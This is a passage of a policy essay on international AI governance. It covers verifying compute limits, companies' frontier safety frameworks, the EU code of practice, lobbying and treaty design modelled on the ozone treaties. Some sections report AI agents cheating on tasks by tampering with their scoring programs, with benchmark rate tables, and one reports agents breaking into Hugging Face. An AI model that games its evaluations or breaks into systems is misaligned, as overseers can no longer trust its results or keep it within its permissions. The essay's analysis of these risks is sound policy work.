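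Some monitoring doesn't need permission, though. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used commercial satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment on the roofs, and found signs that the buildings were in use, such as water vapour and moving fans. They used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside, and concluded that the site had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American one.

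A private research group could therefore find and roughly measure a rival's large data centre from outside. Governments with spy satellites should do better. But Cottier and Bye's 90 per cent range runs from the equivalent of 36,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 141,000, almost a fourfold difference. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Satellites could probably expose a huge undeclared site, but they could not show that a declared one was respecting a limit on training, because photographs don't show what the chips are computing.

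Closer checks create risks of their own. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors confirming the number of chips in a data centre might also learn about its security systems. A rival that helped to design the checking tools could hide a flaw in them and later use it to fake compliance. Either risk could make a government less willing to sign, even if it did not intend to cheat.

One proposal is to limit what each side can see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An AI equivalent would confirm a specific claim, such as the amount of computation used in a training run, without revealing anything else about the model. Developing the tools in public, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would make it harder to keep weaknesses hidden. The technology is still immature, and it would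 have to withstand physical tampering by the country being checked.

Bucknall and colleagues also favour shared protocols, which could define what counts as an AI incident or describe how to protect model weights without disclosing any developer's own defences. Sharing computing infrastructure is harder, since a rival could use it for its own projects. American and Chinese scientists also have some experience working together on AI safety. Since 2017, more foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers have been based in China than in any other country, though most of these papers have no foreign author.

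Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed to the Security Council that governments begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's commitments. Starting there makes sense between rivals because neither the United States nor China would gain much by breaking such a ban. Each could therefore sign with weaker checks than it would demand for a limit on training, where a country that cheated could take the lead.

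## Firms as negotiators and as influences on their governments

AI companies face much the same problem as rival states. A developer that delays a model to make it safer may fall behind one that doesn't. But a company, unlike a great power, is subject to a government, so Underdal's law fits companies better when they deal with each other than when they deal with a regulator. Companies can also affect a treaty indirectly by changing what their own government will accept.

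### Promises that depend on rivals

Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, their main joint promise, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. METR, which evaluates frontier models, listed twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled before Anthropic rewrote its framework in 2026. The list includes ten of the sixteen signatories. Mistral is not on it, nor is Zhipu, the only Chinese signatory.

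Each company chose its own thresholds, so a reluctant signatory could not weaken anyone else's. But each could also decide how much its safeguards should depend on its rivals' behaviour.

Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when it appeared. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework in August 2026. In September, OpenAI was still using the framework to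 classify its new model Astra (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

The equivalent passage in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) is looser. When Google decides whether a model that could be misused is safe enough to release, it considers which other models are publicly available. If those are as capable and have few safeguards, Google says, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google does not promise to announce that it has relied on this reasoning or to stay ahead of the rival. It may also consider its protection of model weights adequate if it matches the security that others give to similar models. The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

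GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company replaced that approach with a less firm one in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

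Anthropic still promises to delay its most powerful models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes the lead is significant. If all competitors with comparable models can make such arguments, it will wait until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if even one competitor has a comparable model and cannot make such an argument. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not promise to pause.

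### How one careless company could lower the others' safeguards

Suppose companies X, Y and Z have equally capable models, with safeguards at levels 8, 6 and 2. Somebody who wants help with a weapon will use Z's model, so the danger depends mainly on the weakest safeguards. X and Y can each conclude, correctly, that relaxing their own safeguards would add little risk as long as they stay above Z, so both drop to 3.

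| | X | Y | Z | Weakest safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| X and Y relax | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Z then improves | 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Z improves and X and Y had never relaxed | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The weakest level stays at 2 when X and Y relax their safeguards, so the harm appears only later. If a regulator or a scandal forces Z up to 8, the weakest level rises only to 3, when it could have risen to 6. Z also has less reason to improve voluntarily, since it can now justify weak safeguards by pointing to X and Y, as they did by pointing to Z. A fourth company at level 1 could lead the others to relax again. OpenAI's clause has no rule for restoring safeguards once the careless rival has improved.

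This differs somewhat from Underdal's law, in which a reluctant state weakens a treaty by refusing to sign anything stronger. Z lowers the others' standards through what it releases, and it can do so without taking part in a negotiation or having a veto. But Anthropic expects a similar result if one developer pauses alone, with the developers that have the weakest protections setting the pace. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

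Several things limit the pull. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents the two companies from undercutting each other in turn. Careless companies that are well behind don't trigger the clauses, which apply only when the rival's model is about as capable. Anthropic also promises to keep its existing protections against helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, whatever other companies do.

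The reasoning also applies only to some dangers. A criminal who can already get help from Z gains little from a second poorly safeguarded model. But if the danger is that a company's own agents escape its control, a second careless company adds a second source of accidents. Google seems to recognise this difference, since it considers other companies' safeguards when deciding whether to release a model that people could misuse, but not when the danger is that a model could automate AI research.

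OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 is also evidence against a simple race to the bottom. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that the company paused some of its frontier training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, when it also had evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Constantin puts the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20 per cent. OpenAI accepted the pause and the overhead without a promise that its rivals would do the same. But its own agents had caused the breach, so it had reasons to act that another company might not have had.

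A common standard would remove companies' temptation to relax their own, but competition law may prevent them from agreeing on one. It can treat a pact among rivals to delay products as a cartel.

### What a company can refuse

A regulator does not need such a pact. The EU's AI Act places duties on every developer that sells general-purpose models in Europe, and a code of practice describes one way to meet them. Appointed independent experts wrote the code after taking comments from companies, campaigners, researchers and governments. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final version in July 2025.

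The second draft of the code listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that they could choose to consider, and members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act protested. The final code partly reversed this change. Developers must always assess four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

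No public evidence shows that the drafters changed the treatment of discrimination in the third draft to win a particular company's signature. Companies had lobbied for a lighter code, and the change may have been a concession to the least willing of them. The drafters may also have thought that discrimination did not belong in the same category as catastrophic risks.

The code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

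Meta's refusal to sign did not exempt it from the law. Any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is in the systemic-risk category, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Companies that have not signed must show compliance by other means, as must xAI for the chapters it did not sign. From August 2026, the Act lets the European Commission fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

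This changes the fallback that Underdal assumed, because a company that rejects the code can't simply go on as before. It must still comply with the Act, and signing may just be the easier way to do so. The drafters could therefore ask for more than the least willing company liked. METR (2025) quotes a commitment in the code to adopt "a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", which ties signatories to the best current practice, so a signatory could not easily justify falling behind by pointing to a less careful rival. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, its Frontier Governance Framework, explaining how its practices align with the code and with California's law on frontier AI (OpenAI, 2026).

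Companies have some power to refuse a rule. They can challenge it in court or keep a product out of the market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its models from Europe. A company's acceptance limit is then the point at which leaving the market costs less than complying, which is high for a market as large as the EU and low for a small country. The US government could reach further because it can regulate how American developers train models as well as what they sell.

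### What a government can get approved at home

Companies therefore have good reason to influence their government before it promises anything abroad. The standard theory of how domestic politics affects diplomacy is the two-level game, which the political scientist Robert Putnam described in 1988. A government bargains with other governments at one level, and at the other it must win approval at home from a legislature or from groups whose support it needs. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win this approval the "win-set". A deal is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

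In the worked example, C's government would sign a standard of up to 4. Suppose a domestic group that can block ratification benefits only half as much from the protection as the government does. That group would accept nothing above 2, so C's limit would fall to 2, and the three countries' total gain would fall from 36 to 24. A group that would accept 5 would make no difference, because the government's own limit is lower.

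C's government might even welcome the obstacle. If A could otherwise have pushed C to accept 4, where C gains nothing, an agreement at 2 leaves C with a gain of 2. Putnam took this idea from Thomas Schelling, who argued that negotiators can often get better terms when their ability to make concessions is limited. But if every government limits its own ability to concede, there may be no agreement that all can ratify.

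No AI company can block a treaty itself. In the United States, it has to persuade enough senators to oppose the treaty or make signing politically damaging for the president. If lobbying made C's government lose 0.5 in support for each unit of strictness, C's b would in effect fall from 2 to 1.5 and its acceptance limit from 4 to 3.

#### Lobbying for weaker rules

In June 2023 Time magazine published a paper about the EU's AI Act that OpenAI had sent to European officials the previous year. The paper argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, and the text the European Parliament approved did not treat them that way. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for global AI regulation at the time.

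The other case fits Putnam's theory more closely. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of the most general models should follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had warned that strict rules would hurt European companies, and a former French digital minister, Cédric O, was advising Mistral. The governments also wanted national champions, so the companies may have had little persuading to do. The three governments did not get everything they wanted, since the duties in the final Act are binding.

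Political spending has since become more important in the United States. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes most state-level AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates in favour of AI safeguards. It is too early to say whether either side has changed how a senator would vote on a treaty, and no treaty on frontier models has come before the Senate.

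### Companies that want strict rules

Anthropic's donation is evidence that industry does not always lower its government's limit. A company that already meets a strict standard pays little when a government imposes it, while its rivals may pay a lot. The company may therefore gain by supporting the standard, a strategy economists call "raising rivals' costs". If a rule costs company X 1 unit and its rival Z 5 units, X gains overall if it wins more than 1 unit's worth of business from Z. American banks similarly objected less to strict capital rules once Japanese banks had to obey them too.

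OpenAI now asks for binding rules as well. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to impose safety and security requirements on frontier developers. It also calls for developers to act collectively, with government backing, to keep safety in step with capabilities. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*.

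The next day the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how unequally one such standard might affect firms. The tracker includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. The rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results for older models and for xAI. The last column shows how far each model's rate would have to fall to meet a hypothetical limit of 5 per cent.

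| Model | Developer | Cheating rate | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | None |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | None |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% | 73% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | 92% |

OpenAI could accept a 5 per cent limit immediately for its newest models, but xAI would have to change Grok a great deal or withdraw it from the market. The four open-weight models in the test, with rates between 16.6 and 44.1 per cent, would also fail. If these companies needed one another's consent, xAI would probably be the least willing to agree, and the others might have to settle for a much weaker limit. A regulator could set the limit at 5 per cent without their consent.

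However, the tracker does not measure how much damage a typical instance of cheating would do, how willing a company is to be regulated, or what it would cost to reduce a model's cheating. Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, so the company may already know how to bring the higher rates down. The measurements are also imprecise. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so nobody could be sure that it met the standard. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to developers.

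Another test could produce a different ranking. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five of the models it tested cheating on hacking tasks. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), all five came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and they cheated at rates from 7.8 to 14.1 per cent. Those models were older than the ones at the top of Gray Swan's list, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that no single number measures how much a company's models cheat. Google's newest models are among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of whether agents obey hostile instructions hidden in their material. Each company therefore has a reason to favour the test on which its models do well.

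A company's support for strict rules also tends to stop at what it can already do. A company whose own safety practices are at level 8 would like a law at that level but may oppose one at level 9. Regulators who rely on such support could bring companies with weaker practices up to the leaders' level and then find the leaders resisting anything stricter. A commercial motive does not make a proposed rule bad, and no one can tell from OpenAI's or Anthropic's proposals how much of their support is commercial.

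For a treaty, the location of such companies matters more than their number. If companies in A persuaded their government to value the protection at 9 instead of 8, A's acceptance limit would rise from 16 to 18, but the treaty could still be no stricter than 4. The same one-point increase in C would raise C's limit from 4 to 6. OpenAI and Anthropic are in the United States, currently the least willing party, so their support for strict rules could make more difference than the same support from a European developer. Their support has not so far changed President Trump's opposition to global rules.

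## Whether a weak first agreement grows stricter

Underdal's law concerns the first agreement that states reach and doesn't predict whether its weak standard will still bind them ten years later. If weak treaties usually grow stricter, a modest AI agreement could be worth signing even if it changes little at first. Otherwise, governments that want stricter rules might do better to wait.

### How a weak agreement can grow

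To reach stricter rules, states usually first sign a framework convention, which sets general duties such as cooperating in research, and later add specific limits in separate treaties called protocols. The ozone negotiations made this approach popular. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer obliged its members to take "appropriate" measures without naming any. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later.

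DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, points out that the talks began before anyone had seen the chemicals in question destroy the ozone layer. A framework agreement let governments start negotiating while they still disagreed about the science. DeSombre doubts that they could have agreed in 1985, or even in 1987, on everything the treaty later covered.

Shared data can also change what a reluctant state will accept. Members of the Montreal Protocol had to report their production, imports and exports every year. Expert panels had to advise them before each review of the limits, and reviews were due in 1990 and at least every four years after that. In the worked example, evidence of a greater danger would raise C's b and therefore C's acceptance limit. The existing standard has also become the fallback, so under unanimity the most willing party can veto any weakening.

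### The ozone limits from 1987 to 1992

The original Montreal Protocol, reprinted in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), froze industrialised countries' consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989. The limit was to fall to 80 per cent of that level in July 1993 and to 50 per cent in July 1998. Members rewrote the schedule twice before the second cut was due, as UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* and *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting* record.

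| Year | Limit under the 1987 text (% of 1986 consumption) | After London, 1990 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In London the members dropped the cut due in 1993 but made the later ones much deeper. The original schedule would have let a country consume, over the years 1994 to 2000, a total of 4.85 times what it consumed in 1986. The London schedule reduced this to 2.45 times, and the Copenhagen schedule to 0.5 times, apart from uses that members agreed were essential. Members also tightened the limits on halons, which are chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The 1987 text only froze halon consumption from 1992, London set a phase-out by 2000, and Copenhagen brought the phase-out forward to 1994.

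The members made these changes through a procedure called adjustment. They must first try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two thirds of those voting can change the limits. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. In 1987 the majority also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption. The London meeting replaced that condition with a requirement that the change win a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other members voting.

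Adjustments apply only to substances the protocol already covers. Adding a substance requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. DeSombre reports that by September 1999 the protocol had 170 parties, but only 136 had joined the London amendment, 99 the Copenhagen one and 24 the one agreed in Montreal in 1997. If the faster phase-outs had needed ratification too, dozens of countries could have stayed on the old schedule for years.

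The 1987 text also made the stricter outcome the default. The 50 per cent cut would take effect unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing two thirds of the members' consumption, decided otherwise. An earlier draft in UNEP's records would have let two thirds of the parties cancel the cut even if they represented as little as half of global consumption. Under the final rule, governments with slightly more than a third of either the votes or the consumption could keep the cut in place.

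It's hard to say how much the adjustment rule achieved by itself. DeSombre thinks ozone was in several ways an easy problem. American chemical companies already faced regulation at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face it too, and companies developing substitutes stood to gain from worldwide demand. Important states were therefore becoming willing to accept stricter terms just as the rule made it possible to outvote a laggard. The treaty did keep growing. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes from seven meetings, most recently the thirtieth, and by 2012 the treaty controlled nearly 100 substances, according to UNEP's *Achievements in Stratospheric Ozone Protection* (2012).

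### How a weak agreement can stay weak

Climate negotiators used the same design with less success. *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus, 2008) describes the 1992 climate convention as a declaration of good intentions that almost every country signed. When the Kyoto Protocol followed in 1997, only 38 states accepted limits on their emissions. *Getting to Results* (Greenspan Bell, 2014) reports that several reviews of environmental treaties raised fundamental doubts about the model diplomats had followed since 1972.

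One reason is that under unanimity the least willing party can veto tightening as easily as the most willing can veto weakening. A weak treaty can also make the reluctant party harder to move. With no treaty in place, C will accept a standard of up to 4. If a treaty already sets the standard at 1, C gains 1.5 from it and will accept only changes that leave it at least as well off, so its limit falls to 3. In general, an existing standard below C's favourite lowers C's limit by the level of that standard.

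| Standard already in force | C's limit if b = 2 | C's limit if b = 3 | C's limit if b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Suppose A could get C to agree to the strictest standard C would accept. A first treaty at 2 then leads to a stricter standard than waiting would only if the treaty itself raises C's b by more than 1, because after signing A loses its best threat, which was to leave C with no agreement. (If C could always get the standard it likes best, A would lose nothing by signing a first treaty at 2.) The Vienna Convention on ozone avoided this problem because it set no limits on ozone-depleting substances. It produced research and regular meetings without giving reluctant states a weak standard to keep if later talks failed.

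A weak text can also relieve political pressure. After a serious AI incident, voters might demand action, and a government could sign a reporting agreement and tell them it had acted. By the time the agreement proved inadequate, voters might have lost interest. This effect is hard to document because nobody can observe the stricter treaty that might otherwise have followed.

Research is mixed on whether agreements deepen. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups of states start with shallow trade agreements because their preferences differ, but expect group size to matter less in follow-up agreements. In the model in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, a small coalition can grow over time, but broad and shallow agreements are short-lived.

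### When a broad or modest agreement achieves more

So far, admitting a reluctant state has meant accepting a weaker standard for everyone. In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) argues that this follows from requiring every member to adopt the same policy. He criticizes Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's advice to start with a small group of committed states. If eleven states vote on one common level of pollution, the state sixth most willing to cut pollution decides the level. If only the five most willing states join, the third most willing decides, so the small group sets a stricter standard.

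In Gilligan's own model, each member can take on a different obligation. A randomly chosen state proposes a separate pollution limit for each state it invites. If any of them refuses, bargaining continues with a new proposer. If a member later cheats on the treaty, the others punish it by returning to their old pollution levels for a time.

In his numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth, more reluctant state would emit 2, for a total of 6.

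| | Proposer | Each of three other willing states | Reluctant state | Total pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty without the reluctant state | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.47 |
| Treaty with all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

Including the reluctant state leads three of the other four to cut more. They benefit from its cuts, so the proposer can ask more of them and still get them to sign. The reluctant state would rather stay out and let the others make the cuts, but the model rules this out by assuming that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation, since real treaties usually take effect without everyone's acceptance. He also finds that the conflict between breadth and depth can return if all members must adopt the same policy.

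*Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) adds that depth has several dimensions, so a treaty can be demanding in only some respects. An AI agreement might require full inspection of countries with frontier developers and only incident reports from the rest. Uneven limits on training, however, would still draw developers to the country with the loosest limits.

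Finus and Maus (2008), in *Modesty May Pay!*, develop Finus's earlier case that modest targets attract more members, and find that such a treaty still falls short of full cooperation. The gain from modesty can be large, as Barrett's simple pollution model shows. In that model, no coalition larger than three survives if members do what is best for their group. With ten countries, the three members remove 3 units each and the seven outsiders 1 each, for a total of 16. If members instead promise only 35 per cent of what would be best for their group, and those who remain keep to this rule when somebody leaves, a coalition of all ten is just stable. Each member then removes 3.5 units, for a total of 35. Full cooperation would remove 100, but no member would have a reason to stay.

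The modest treaty succeeds here because every unit of pollution removed does the same amount of good. Some AI standards are similar, since each additional country that reports incidents or secures its model weights helps a little. A limit on training may be different, because models may become dangerous only above a certain capability. In that case, a limit set higher than that would protect nobody, no matter how many states signed it.

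### How AI standards lose their force

A tonne of CFCs did about as much damage in 1998 as in 1987, so a 50 per cent cut remained as useful while governments argued about the next one. AI standards go out of date much faster. METR tracks the progress of AI models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. In November 2026, it estimated that the time horizon on mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months.

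If a treaty allows revisions every two years, time horizons that double every 3.6 months would double about 6.7 times between revisions, growing roughly a hundredfold.

| Time between revisions | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 2 years | 6.7 | 100 times |
| 4 years | 13.3 | 10,000 times |

At this pace, if the best models could manage an eight-hour task when negotiators wrote a rule, the best models two years later would manage tasks of about 800 hours, or five months of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the pace will last, and a longer time horizon doesn't make a model proportionally more dangerous. But a test written for models that can work alone for a day would reveal little about models that can work on a project for months.

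The procedure that worked for ozone would be slow by this measure. Members must receive a proposed adjustment six months before the meeting that votes on it, and the decision normally takes effect six months after members are notified. Even if nobody objected, a proposal would take a year to come into force, long enough for time horizons to grow tenfold.

Computing thresholds loosen as algorithms improve, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that even a limit below current practice would not stop progress. A ban on a specific ability, such as a model's ability to copy itself to new computers without help, would not loosen in this way and would affect more developers as models improved. Finke thinks such rules may be possible, but nobody has yet defined capability levels in a way that developers could not get around.

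### Ways to keep a standard up to date

Negotiators can plan for this when they write the treaty. The remedies differ mainly in what happens if the members later disagree, and a reluctant government will look at that before it signs. The last column below is a judgement about the United States, currently the least willing party.

| Remedy | If members later disagree | Likely American resistance at signature |
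|---|---|---|
| Regular review | The old standard continues | Low |
| Expiry date | The standard ends | Low |
| Right to withdraw | The dissatisfied state leaves | Low |
| Scheduled tightening | The standard gets stricter | High |
| Experts decide when to relax a limit | The limit continues until they are satisfied | High |
| Revision by majority | The majority decides | Very high |

The United States would probably accept regular reviews more readily than other remedies meant to tighten a standard, because a review obliges governments only to look at the evidence. The Montreal Protocol's reviews led to stricter limits, but its members also had a way to impose those limits. If any member could end a review without a decision, holding one every few months would mostly produce reports rather than stricter limits.

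An expiry date would suit the United States even better, and the more willing states would object. Finke adds that developers who expected a limit to lapse could prepare for a burst of training. But an expiry date does not always favour reluctant states. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

#### Conditions for ending a limit

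Finke examined how an agreement between China and NATO members to cap training computation could end. He surveyed nine earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, and found that none specifies what must be achieved for the whole treaty to end. They mostly set rules for a single state that wants to leave.

Finke recommends that a new organisation spend five years working out the conditions under which more powerful AI could be developed safely. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would then have to accept them. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. Until then, a state could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre,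 so members could still respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

These conditions concern when to relax a limit, but a computing cap also needs tightening as algorithms improve. Under Finke's plan, a party that wanted the cap to end could refuse both the conditions and the extension. He suggests that the agreement could instead name a smaller group of states whose approval would be enough. That would help only if the group excluded the least willing party, and the United States would be very unlikely to sign if it were excluded. It might also resist letting experts decide, which Finke expects governments to see as a limit on their sovereignty.

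The right to withdraw matters most for a government that has used it before. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and it has twice given notice that it would leave the Paris climate agreement. No state has withdrawn from the ozone treaties, which also permit withdrawal. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically develop frontier AI.

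#### Stricter limits that C would sign

Revision by majority vote does the most to stop a standard from falling behind, but it is also the remedy a reluctant party has most reason to refuse. Suppose a treaty lasts for two equal periods and B has the deciding vote in the second, so the standard rises to 5. C would lose 2.5 in the second period, and the most it can gain in the first is 2, at its favourite standard. If C cannot leave the treaty, it won't sign at any starting level.

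C would find a schedule fixed in advance easier to accept. If the standard started at 2 and rose to 4.8, C would gain 2 in the first period and lose about 1.9 in the second, for a small net gain. It could therefore accept 4.8 as a later step, even though the highest permanent standard it would accept is 4. Once the second period began, however, C would be better off leaving unless leaving would lose it more than 1.9. The 50 per cent cut in the original ozone treaty was a scheduled step of this kind.

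*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is the boldest proposal for rapid revision. It accompanies a book that argues against building AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. If delay posed a security risk, the head of a new agency could change that threshold immediately, for 30 days. The change would last longer only if a council of 15 states approved it, by simple majority if it could not reach consensus within 24 hours. The United States and China would each have a permanent seat but no veto. This procedure could keep pace with the technology, but a government that rejects global limits altogether would be very unlikely to let eight other states tighten one within a day.

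An AI agreement could use majority voting more narrowly, much as the ozone treaty separates adjustments from amendments. A technical body could replace outdated test questions every few weeks by majority vote, while lowering the computing threshold or banning a new category of models would still need each government's consent. The United States would have less reason to resist this arrangement at signature. But the boundary between the two kinds of change would be hard to maintain, because harder test questions can make a standard stricter without changing its text.
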